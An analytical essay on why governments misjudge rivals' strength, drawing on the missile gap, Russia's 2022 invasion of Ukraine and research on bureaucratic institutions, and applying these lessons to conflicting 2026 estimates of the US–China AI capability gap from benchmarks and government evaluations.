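Much of what agencies collect about a rival is incomplete or ambiguous. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are often inevitable and that their causes are "political and psychological more often than organizational" (quoted in Mastro 2025, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*). He doubted that better procedures would help much. He also warned that reforms are dangerous if they make governments overconfident about predicting threats (cited in Renz 2023, *Western Estimates of Russian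 Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*).

Analysts fill gaps in their evidence with assumptions, some of which are very hard to test. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis describes two that misled American analysts. In 1978 they believed the Shah of Iran would crush the protests against him if his rule were in real danger. Because he held back, they concluded he was safe, and little short of his fall could have proved them wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they believed Saddam Hussein was hiding banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but they expected that from a government that was good at hiding things. Jervis thought the belief was plausible at the time and that the analysts' main mistake was being so sure of it.

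Leaders then judge for themselves what the analysts send them. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give most weight to vivid, first-hand information, such as their impressions of a rival leader in a face-to-face meeting. Intelligence agencies concentrate on their own specialism, typically military hardware. Leaders and agencies can therefore draw different conclusions from the same signals, as Mastro explains. Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of intentions, but the same habits could distort estimates of strength. A president who found a rival leader timid might discount an accurate estimate of that country's tanks, and an agency that counts tanks well may overlook whether their crews will fight.

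Officials may also tell a leader what he wants to hear. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia's security services, wrote in 2016 that Russian intelligence officers felt they had to "sugarcoat" their reports to suit Vladimir Putin or risk dismissal. Small exaggerations add up as a report moves through the ranks. Suppose a brigade is 60% ready for combat and each of four levels of command raises the figure by a tenth, so that the defence minister reads 88%. He could correct for this if he knew how much each level added, but the officers who exaggerate have good reason to conceal it.

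### Leaders who shut out their own officials

Leaders sometimes make it harder for themselves to get accurate information. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost compares the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise a leader. He calls the rules integrated if officials can easily reach the leader and can also see and challenge one another's information. Under siloed rules, each agency reports to the leader separately, so nobody catches its mistakes. Under fragmented rules, the leader decides largely without the agencies, and officials have little reason to gather information that the leader won't use.

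For much of Nikita Khrushchev's time in power, neither the Soviet foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main decision-making bodies. Pakistan in the 1990s had a cabinet committee where officials could brief the prime minister, but they had few ways to share information with each other beforehand.

Jost calculates that since the Second World War, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. To explain why some do better, he classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions achieved their goals more often. Mastro thinks the biggest statistical contribution of Jost's book is its finding that institutional design is a better predictor of how states fare in crises than whether they are democracies.

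He also examined cases in which officials had doubts that didn't reach the leader or didn't influence him.

| Decision | What the leader believed | What officials knew or feared |
|---|---|---|
| India sets up outposts on land disputed with China, 1961 | China was unlikely to retaliate | Chinese deployments made the outposts impossible to hold |
| The United States escalates in Vietnam, 1965 | Escalation was the best remaining hope of winning | Repeated wargames showed that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency |
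| China ambushes Soviet troops on the border, 1969 | Moscow would respond by easing tensions | The Soviet threat might be less severe than Mao thought, and alternatives to fighting might work better |
| Pakistan seizes heights at Kargil in Kashmir, 1999 | Other countries would not react strongly | Other countries were unlikely to tolerate it |

The Indian and American cases involved judgments about relative power, because officials doubted that their own side could succeed. The Chinese and Pakistani leaders mainly misjudged how others would react.

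Leaders who shut out well-informed officials accept the risk of misjudging a rival because those officials can embarrass them in public or even overthrow them. Mao allowed wider discussion in a crisis over Taiwan in 1962, but shut officials out as he came to distrust them during the Cultural Revolution. Lyndon Johnson, who feared dissent and cared most about domestic policy, sidelined the National Security Council and made decisions about Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches.

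Comparing one country at different times gives better evidence than comparing different countries, because much of its history and culture stays the same. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* reports that China has been more prone to miscalculate under fragmented or siloed institutions than under integrated ones. India had fragmented institutions when it lost a border war to China in 1962. It later integrated them, and Jost credits this with helping it avoid mistakes in its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan. But India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons by then, which gave them another reason for caution.

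Mastro objects that the book treats what officials knew as clear and factual, although such information is often incomplete and different agencies interpret it differently. Officials can also misjudge the odds. In a large bureaucracy, someone will have doubted almost any decision, and a historian who knows how it ended can easily find that person. Judging how well such doubts predict failure would also require counting the times officials worried and the operation succeeded.

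The statistics are similarly limited because they record whether leaders achieved their goals, not whether they estimated the odds correctly. A leader who fears a coup may exclude his officials and gamble on a foreign success, so his insecurity could explain both the institutions and the failure. Mastro notes that American allies are more likely to have integrated institutions, and American support might also help them achieve their goals in a crisis.

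Integrated institutions don't guarantee accurate estimates either. Jost's American example of a well-integrated system is Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council, which he thinks served Eisenhower well in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis. But in those years, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet Union proved that it had the technology by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an ICBM. American analysts still had to guess how many ICBMs it would build.

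In 1955, U.S. intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it never built such a fleet. The historian Kyle Balzer reports in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* that they then predicted, in their 1957 estimate, 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. By that date, the agencies had lowered their figures but disagreed widely.

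| Date and source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1957, forecast | 1,000 |
| June 1961, Air Force intelligence | about 120 |
| June 1961, Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 50 to 100 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy intelligence | only a few |
| September 1961, joint estimate after satellite photography | 10 to 25 |

Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war plans, recalled an even lower figure. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes his recollection that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States was ahead on either count.

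Each military service's estimate of the Soviet force supported its own case for funding. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was its best argument for buying more. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer a low estimate. The low estimate was right, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the government sidelined the Army and Navy's view. Eisenhower could not have decided which service to believe by asking which had an interest in its estimate, because all three did.

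Budgets can't explain the whole error, because the CIA did not buy missiles and it also estimated several times the true number. The Strategy Bridge blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as you would. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to want what the United States would want in its position, and to be able to build it. Forecasts that it would make 500 missiles a year were based on what American industry could do. The historian Lawrence Freedman found that neither the available evidence nor previous experience justified these forecasts.

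After the German invasion of 1941, Soviet leaders worried most about another attack from Europe, and from 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces. Until 1960 the army controlled the missiles, and its commanders had no interest in striking another continent. Because the economy was weak, the leadership decided that a modest force of about 200 ICBMs would be enough to deter the United States.

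The Soviet Union also encouraged the mistake. Khrushchev boasted publicly about his missiles, as Fearon's account would predict of a weaker state, and secrecy made the boasts hard to check. American analysts therefore lacked information that Moscow had good reason to keep private. Better information settled the matter after American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. Within about a year, the official estimate had fallen close to the number that the Army and Navy had defended.

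The belief in a missile gap lasted nearly four years in official estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration did not publicly describe the American lead until that October. By then the United States had rushed its ICBMs into service. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that this hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

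### What the Kremlin expected in Ukraine

The Russian government underestimated Ukraine in 2022. According to Renz, it reportedly assumed that it could quickly replace Volodymyr Zelensky's government with a friendly one and that Ukrainian officials and the public would hardly resist.

The size of the invasion force fits that account. Russia gathered between 150,000 and 200,000 troops for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, while Ukraine's army alone had about 150,000. Russia could expect to take the country with so few troops only if most Ukrainians didn't fight. This evidence is indirect, but it is better than anything officials said after the invasion failed, because Russia chose the size of the force beforehand.

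Putin had some reason for optimism about invading Ukraine in 2022. The historian Hew Strachan, in his prologue to *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), lists Putin's earlier successes in Chechnya, Georgia, Crimea and Syria. Ukrainian forces had barely resisted in Crimea in 2014. Someone who expected the same in 2022 would have underestimated Ukraine without any wish to believe it was weak.

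Bad reporting may have made Putin's misjudgment worse. Some accounts claim that advisers from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, told him Ukraine would put up little resistance, the kind of flattery Galeotti had described six years earlier. Reports about Russia's own army may also have been unreliable. Christopher Dougherty, a defence analyst writing for the American think tank CNAS (2022), points to corruption and falsified reports within the armed forces. If both sets of reports were misleading, Putin may have overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. Without access to the Kremlin's files, though, historians can't tell whether he dismissed accurate warnings or never received them.

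Many people in Washington and London also expected a quick Russian victory over Ukraine in 2022, even though they didn't want one. This suggests that wishful thinking wasn't the only cause of Russia's misjudgment, just as outsiders had shared its low opinion of Japan in 1904. But Western judgments in 2022 weren't fully independent of Russia's. Cohen and O'Brien found that Western specialists on the Russian military often tacitly accepted Russian views of Ukraine as a country without a real national identity.

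### Why the West overrated the Russian army

The study by Cohen and O'Brien, two military historians, examines 181 reports, articles and broadcasts from 2015 to 2022. Some of the forecasts in it were very specific. One analyst thought Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east within 40 minutes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

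In May 2022, Senator Angus King told Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that officials had predicted to senators that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that his agency had been "really focused on the Russian forces at the time".

Estimating relative power requires studying both armies, but hardly anyone had studied Ukraine's. Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports that considered a war from the Ukrainian side. Western soldiers had been training Ukrainian troops since 2014 and were among the most optimistic about them. But Britain treated its trainers' reports as defence cooperation and didn't pass them on to the people assessing the military balance, much as happens in the siloed institutions that Jost describes.

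Analysts who did compare the two sides often used the wrong figures, such as total troop numbers. Russia had more than four times as many active troops as Ukraine in 2020 (900,000 to 209,000), but the force it assembled for the invasion was at most slightly larger than the Ukrainian army. The analysts knew the size of that force, so they could have noticed this from published figures.

Analysts also judged Russia and Ukraine by different standards. They often discussed Ukrainian corruption as a military weakness but rarely mentioned Russian corruption, which was at least as bad. They thought combat in Syria had greatly improved the Russian army, although Russia sent few ground troops there and Syrians did most of the fighting. Analysts gave little weight to the eight years Ukrainian soldiers had spent fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas, in conditions much closer to those of 2022.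 Since 2014 Ukraine had also doubled its number of artillery battalions and cut its guns' deployment time by 80%.

Mirror-imaging again contributed to the misjudgment. Many analysts expected Russia to open its invasion of Ukraine with overwhelming air and missile strikes because the United States had done so in Iraq in 2003. Russia had far more combat aircraft than Ukraine but couldn't coordinate such a campaign.

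Cohen and O'Brien think the profession encouraged exaggeration. Between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the public debate, and they cited and approved of one another's work. Much of the funding came from the US Department of Defense, which gave researchers a reason not to play down Russian strength. Cohen and O'Brien found no sign of dishonesty.

Renz, a specialist on the Russian military, blames politicians and pundits instead. Governments had ignored the Russian army for two decades. As late as January 2014, a NATO college held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that the country mattered much less than before. Russia then seized Crimea, and by June a retired general was telling British members of parliament that it could again mount large conventional operations. The Russian army can't have improved that much in five months. Specialists such as Tor Bukkvoll in Norway warned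 in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger, but their warnings didn't suit governments that wanted to spend more on defence.

She also denies that experts agreed Russia would win quickly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought until January 2022 that a full invasion was unlikely because it would harm Russia too much. Other specialists expected problems with supplies, command and morale.

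Renz is partly addressing a different question from Cohen and O'Brien. Many of the experts she quotes doubted that Russia could occupy Ukraine or gain politically from a war, but someone with those doubts could still expect the Russian army to win the opening battles. Cohen and O'Brien have stronger evidence that many prominent forecasts were wrong about those battles. But they don't report how many of their 181 sources predicted a quick victory, so their claim of a near-consensus is hard to check. If Renz is right, sound analysis existed and politicians ignored it. Berrier's testimony suggests that politicians were not the whole problem, since his own agency had concentrated on the Russians.

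In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland adds that critics suspect the study of trying to discredit people who opposed full support for Ukraine. He also notes that Russia still held 18% of Ukraine in October 2024, and that historians would have called this a Russian victory if the war had ended then. The two armies were still fighting in July 2026, when Jones and McCabe mapped the front in *Russian Blood and Treasure*. A forecast that Kyiv would fall in three days would still be wrong after a modest Russian gain or a long war.

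Rutland cites the political scientist Paul Poast, who thinks the failure was normal because wars are inherently hard to predict. If he is right, the forecasters misjudged who would win and also showed overprecision, because they should have been less certain. Many experts remained confident even after this failure. In January 2023, Foreign Affairs asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. They disagreed widely, but 44 of them rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

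Another possibility is that analysts misjudged Russia's plan more than its army. An article on the website War on the Rocks argues that they expected Russia to follow its own military doctrine, which it mostly didn't. Dougherty calls the plan lunacy and notes that it didn't even put one overall commander in charge. Kofman's *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics* finds that the opening phase defied expectations, but after the first month the war began to follow the usual pattern of large conventional wars.

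On this account, the Kremlin's error caused part of the West's. Russian leaders expected little resistance, so they sent their army in unprepared for a serious fight, and it did worse than it might have under a sensible plan. Cohen and O'Brien reply that poor logistics and tactics would have hurt Russia under any plan, and that there is no evidence that its generals objected to this one. Both explanations are probably partly true, but an analyst who assumes that a rival will use its army well also assumes that the rival has judged relative power correctly.

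### Do the errors run in a predictable direction?

The Americans overestimated Soviet missile strength, and the Kremlin underestimated Ukraine. One hypothesis is that officials overestimate a rival when they are seeking money or preparing to defend themselves, and underestimate it when their leader wants to act. Overestimating a rival in this way is a form of threat inflation, which means presenting or believing a rival to be stronger or more hostile than the evidence supports.

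| Who judged whom | Budgets or preparation at stake? | Did the leader want to act? | Error about the rival's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on German bombers, 1930s | yes | no | overrated |
| The United States on Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | yes | no | overrated |
| Western governments on Russia, 2014–22 | yes | no | overrated |
| India on China, 1961–62 | no | yes | underrated |
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | no | yes | underrated |
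| Russia on Japan, 1904 | no | no | underrated |
| Western analysts on Ukraine, 2022 | no | no | underrated |

Five of the seven cases fit, but the seven are well-known examples, not a random sample. In one exception, the tsar's advisers in 1904 didn't want a war, but they did want to avoid concessions, and a low opinion of Japan helped them justify making none. In the other, Western analysts had no comparable reason to underrate Ukraine. They had mostly not looked at it, which would make their error unmotivated.

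A leader who wants to attack may also exaggerate the threat from a rival while underestimating how hard a war against it would be. Before the 2003 war, the American government overestimated Iraq's weapons and underestimated how hard the country would be to stabilise. Dominic Johnson wrote for RSIS that in 2022 Russia exaggerated the threats to its security while overestimating its ability to remove them by force. The case for war is stronger if the enemy is easy to beat now but will be dangerous later. The hypothesis works better if it distinguishes how much harm a rival could do in future from how well it could resist an attack today.

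Johnson instead thinks people exaggerate bad things about the outside world and good things about themselves, which would lead states to overrate both the threats they face and their own relative strength. This rule fits Russia in 2022, but not the missile gap, when many Americans believed they were falling behind the Soviet Union despite leading it by a wide margin. It also doesn't explain why errors change direction. In the 1960s McNamara hoped that American restraint would persuade the Soviet Union to stop competing, but it kept building, and by the early 1970s its missile force could carry a much heavier payload than the American one.

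Overrating a rival may also be a reasonable precaution. Suppose that each enemy missile a government fails to prepare for would do it nine times as much harm as preparing for one that doesn't exist. The government should then plan for a number that has a 90% chance of being high enough. If its analysts think the rival most likely has 50 missiles, but see a one-in-ten chance of more than 200, it should plan for 200. This becomes a misperception only if officials forget why they chose the number and start treating it as their best guess.

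The American race to build an atomic bomb began as a precaution, because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the fear mistaken but says the scientists were right to act on it, given how little they knew about the German programme.

But overrating a country out of caution can do harm when that country is an ally's enemy. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances made Western governments slower to arm it, since they saw little point in sending weapons to an army they expected to collapse soon. Renz thinks this is hard to verify in hindsight. Rutland notes that governments also held back advanced weapons for other reasons, such as the fear that Russia would capture them.

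### Cases that ended badly

Scholars usually study cases where intelligence failed, which makes failure look more common than it is. Broader counts help, but their results depend heavily on which cases they include. Rutland cites Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries have lost 80% of the wars they started since 1945, more than twice the rate in Singer and Small's count of wars since 1816.

Comparing wars with crises that stayed peaceful is more useful than studying wars alone. Johnson (2004) did this with four cases in *Who dares wins*. He concluded that positive illusions strongly influenced leaders before the First World War and the Vietnam War, but that leaders held them in check during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Four cases can't establish a rule, and a researcher who knows which ones ended in war may find more overconfidence in those.

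Jost's data avoid part of the problem because they include crises that went well for the state that started them. But a leader who receives an accurate warning and decides not to start a crisis is not in the data. If integrated institutions often prevent bad ideas from becoming crises, the data understate their benefits. The data also leave out leaders who were too pessimistic and let a good opportunity pass.

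A government that underrates its rival may attack and discover its mistake, but one that overrates its rival usually holds back, and its mistake can last for decades. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, assumed that Russia could send about 27 battalions against 12 from NATO in a sudden attack on the Baltic states, and Rutland reports that they expected Russia to overrun the region within 36 to 60 hours. Russia's later performance in Ukraine makes that forecast look too pessimistic, but the terrain and the opponent would have been different, and no one knows how such a war would have gone.

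To learn which error is more common, historians would need to sample a government's estimates of its rivals at regular intervals, whether or not a crisis followed, and compare them with the rivals' archives. This would work for counts of missiles and troops, but less well for relative power, because archives don't show who would have won a war that was never fought.

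## Why do readings of the US–China AI gap differ so much?

American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles partly because they couldn't see them. Chinese AI is easier to inspect, since anyone can download and test many of the leading models, yet informed people still disagreed widely in 2026 about the AI gap between the United States and China. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

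Estimates differ because people choose different tests, compare different models and convert scores into gaps differently. Many also have something to gain from a particular answer.

### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight?

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026 and published its scores on tests it had chosen. By those scores, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) then ran its own tests and found that V4 performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

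CAISI committed to its list of tests before it knew the results. Two of the nine tests used questions that weren't public, so those questions were unlikely to be in V4's training data. The results varied greatly from test to test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (newest US model tested) | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions (average of three) | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
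| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating software into another programming language, not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The same evaluator found V4 two points behind the best American model in mathematics, and ahead of Opus 4.6, but 35 points behind on average across the last three rows. Readers could therefore judge the gap very differently depending on which of these results they saw.

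A developer that publishes the tests on which its model does well will make the model look too strong, even if every score is accurate, much as a leader who picks the most promising war plan tends to overrate it. DeepSeek could therefore look better on its own tests without falsifying anything. CAISI reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its own set-up.

CAISI's figure also depends on its choices. It weighted five subjects equally, although two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. Those two tests therefore carried about two fifths of the weight, and V4 did badly on both. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges. Choosing tests in advance prevents an evaluator from picking ones that make a particular model look weak, but it doesn't show that the tests measure what would matter most in a contest between two countries.

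A change in the tests can also look like a change in the gap. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged another Chinese model to be about level with an American one released six months earlier. V4's lag was eight months, but some of the improvement may have come from dropping the abstract puzzles from the July tests. GLM-5.2 scored only slightly better than V4 on most of the tests that both took, and slightly worse on translating software (42% against 44%).

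DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the most capable models available, a more modest estimate than its scores suggested. This admission is better evidence than a boast because a company trying to win customers has little reason to invent it.

Readers still drew opposite conclusions from V4's release. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* agreed that the model was behind and said the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no evidence that Chinese companies were catching up and suggested that the gap might be widening. In May, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) agreed that V4 was behind the frontier but concluded that the gap between the two countries' models was narrower than test scores suggested.

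### How 3% and seven months can both be true

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, which put the average gap at 10 to 15% over the previous year, then at 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's figure of 3% comes from the same service and followed DeepSeek's release of a newer model in September.

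A shrinking percentage gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is getting closer in time. Suppose the best American score on a test rises from 60 to 80, then 90, then 95, at seven-month intervals, and the best Chinese model reaches each score exactly seven months later. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then to 5, while the lag stays at seven months.

| Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap as a share of the American score | Lag |
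|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 25% | 7 months |
| 90 | 80 | 11% | 7 months |
| 95 | 90 | 5% | 7 months |

The percentage gap falls by four fifths even though the lag doesn't change. Scores can't exceed 100, so the leader's gains shrink near the top and the follower's score moves closer to the leader's. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures may reflect real catching up, but the percentages alone can't show that.

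The best-known percentage comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the top American model scored 1,503 points in March, 2.7% more than the top Chinese model. The points work like chess ratings and depend on which of two models' answers people prefer. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the lead to 1.6% without any change in people's preferences.

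The gap in that ranking had been only 0.4% in February 2025. So a report that the two countries had nearly reached parity rested partly on a lead that was larger than a year earlier.

A lag in months is easier to understand, but it fluctuates. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that China appears to fall a day further behind for every day without a new model, then appears to catch up when one arrives. Suppose a new Chinese model comes out every three months, and each is five months behind at release. The lag then repeatedly rises to eight months and drops back to five, even though Chinese developers are making steady progress. Depending on when an official checks, they could wrongly conclude that China is failing or that it has made a breakthrough.

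The conversion from points to months is also uncertain. Epoch AI compared models that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with models that companies keep closed. It found that the downloadable models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement. Someone could therefore describe the same gap as four months or as more than eight.

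Both kinds of figure measure distance from the most capable model, which may not be what the Chinese government cares about most. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of the constraints on their industry and the government's priorities. JPMorganChase thinks the United States is betting on having the best models, and China on using cheaper ones throughout its economy. If China is right about how AI produces power, a seven-month lag matters less than Americans suppose.

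### The week America's lead was gone

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was two rankings by the evaluator Arena. In one, for designing the parts of websites that users see, K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, for text, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

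K3 was a strong model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found it at the frontier in writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful in a country short of chips. It also came third on a broader index of nine tests. But RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that these rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the company hadn't released to the public. The rankings therefore compared K3 with the models American companies were selling, which weren't the best they had.

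Estimates made within days of the release ranged from weeks to half a year. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. He cited new models from Moonshot and from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at perhaps three to five months. The LessWrong essay put it at four months or more, most likely six, and noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly what the existing Chinese trend line would have predicted.

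Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US–China competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on". He also wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a busy official is more likely to remember the title.

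A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint study of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven.

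The other test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code they liked, the most serious kind of control, in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 never did, but because the test gives credit for partial progress, it still scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. A reader could therefore conclude from the same test either that K3 had failed completely or that Chinese models were improving quickly.

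The evaluators called their results preliminary and used few tests. They switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so ordinary customers couldn't have got the same results. Also, nobody was defending the simulated network.

These results are consistent with the Arena rankings, since designing a web page and breaking into a network are different skills. But a government that wants to know who would win a conflict should care much more about the ability to break into networks, where K3 was furthest behind. The headline about America's lead was based on tests that were a poor measure of relative power.

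By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the broader index, behind new American models, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). The report's headline still described China as closing the gap.

In Washington, people used K3 to argue for opposite policies. The LessWrong essay says David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, seized on reports that K3 had done a defensive security task that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had refused. He concluded that American models should be willing to do anything K3 can. Others wanted to restrict Chinese models, and Interconnects cites reports that a year earlier the Commerce Department had considered cutting several Chinese developers off from American customers. In Shanghai the same week, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to developing AI openly and spreading it around the world, and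 K3 made that policy look like a success.

### Who gains from which reading?

JPMorganChase points out that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or problems. Public claims about the gap therefore often come from people with a stake in it.

| Claim about the gap | Who could use it | What they could argue |
|---|---|---|
| China has nearly caught up | Chipmakers | Export controls have failed, so American companies may as well sell China chips |
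| | American AI companies | Safety rules would hand China the lead |
| | Officials who want stronger controls | Chips and know-how are still leaking to China |
| | Chinese developers and state media | Chinese models are as good as American ones and cost less |
| China is well behind | American AI companies | The best models are worth their high price |
| | Officials who defend existing controls | The controls are working |

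American AI companies want customers and investors to believe that their lead is large, but they may want regulators to believe that it is small. Officials can defend export controls whether the evidence shows a large gap or a small one, much as British politicians in the 1930s could cite the same German bombers as a reason for appeasement or for rearmament. Knowing someone's interests is therefore often not enough to predict whether their estimate of the gap will be high or low.

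Some of these interests are large. Axios noted that a cheap model close to the frontier threatens the prices American companies can charge and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July, and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Z.ai described its model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the non-public software test.

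But having a stake in a conclusion isn't proof of bias, because people often choose jobs that suit the views they already hold. A lobbyist may work for a chipmaker because he has long thought that export controls are a mistake, and he could be right. A better sign of motivated bias would be an estimate that changed with his stake while the evidence stayed the same.

CAISI could want to show that the export controls work, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers them. But it also published findings favorable to Chinese models. It reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used instructions supplied by Z.ai, which raised the scores by 5 to 10%. Its estimate of eight months for V4 is close to Epoch AI's average of seven. An agency determined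 to make Chinese models look weak would probably have behaved differently, though CAISI's choice of subjects could still be biased.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. DeepSeek's admission is one example. Moonshot also published results that placed K3 below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its claims were more cautious than the American headline. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind. His estimate is optimistic by CAISI's standards, but even in a state newspaper he didn't claim that China had caught up. But modesty can also serve the speaker's interest, since a Chinese company that fears American sanctions may prefer to look less threatening.

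People with no stake in the matter could also mislead American officials. A journalist who writes that the US lead has vanished will attract more readers than one who writes that it is five months instead of seven. The most extreme reading can therefore reach officials first even if everyone is honest.

### Does China's progress come from copying?

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. The US government has also accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News. Some people who followed the controversy concluded that Chinese companies make good models only by stealing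 intellectual property, a view that Interconnects calls wrong. The accusations do not establish whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress or one factor among several.

Estimates of relative power depend partly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. If copying is the main reason for that progress, China needs access to those models, and the United States could widen the gap by cutting it off. China might stay close behind but couldn't take the lead. If copying is a minor factor, a crackdown would achieve much less, and officials who counted on it would be underrating their rival. JPMorganChase calls the belief that China can imitate but not innovate a fallacy that gave some American policymakers and companies a false sense of security. The tsar's advisers were similarly sure that Japan couldn't match a European army.

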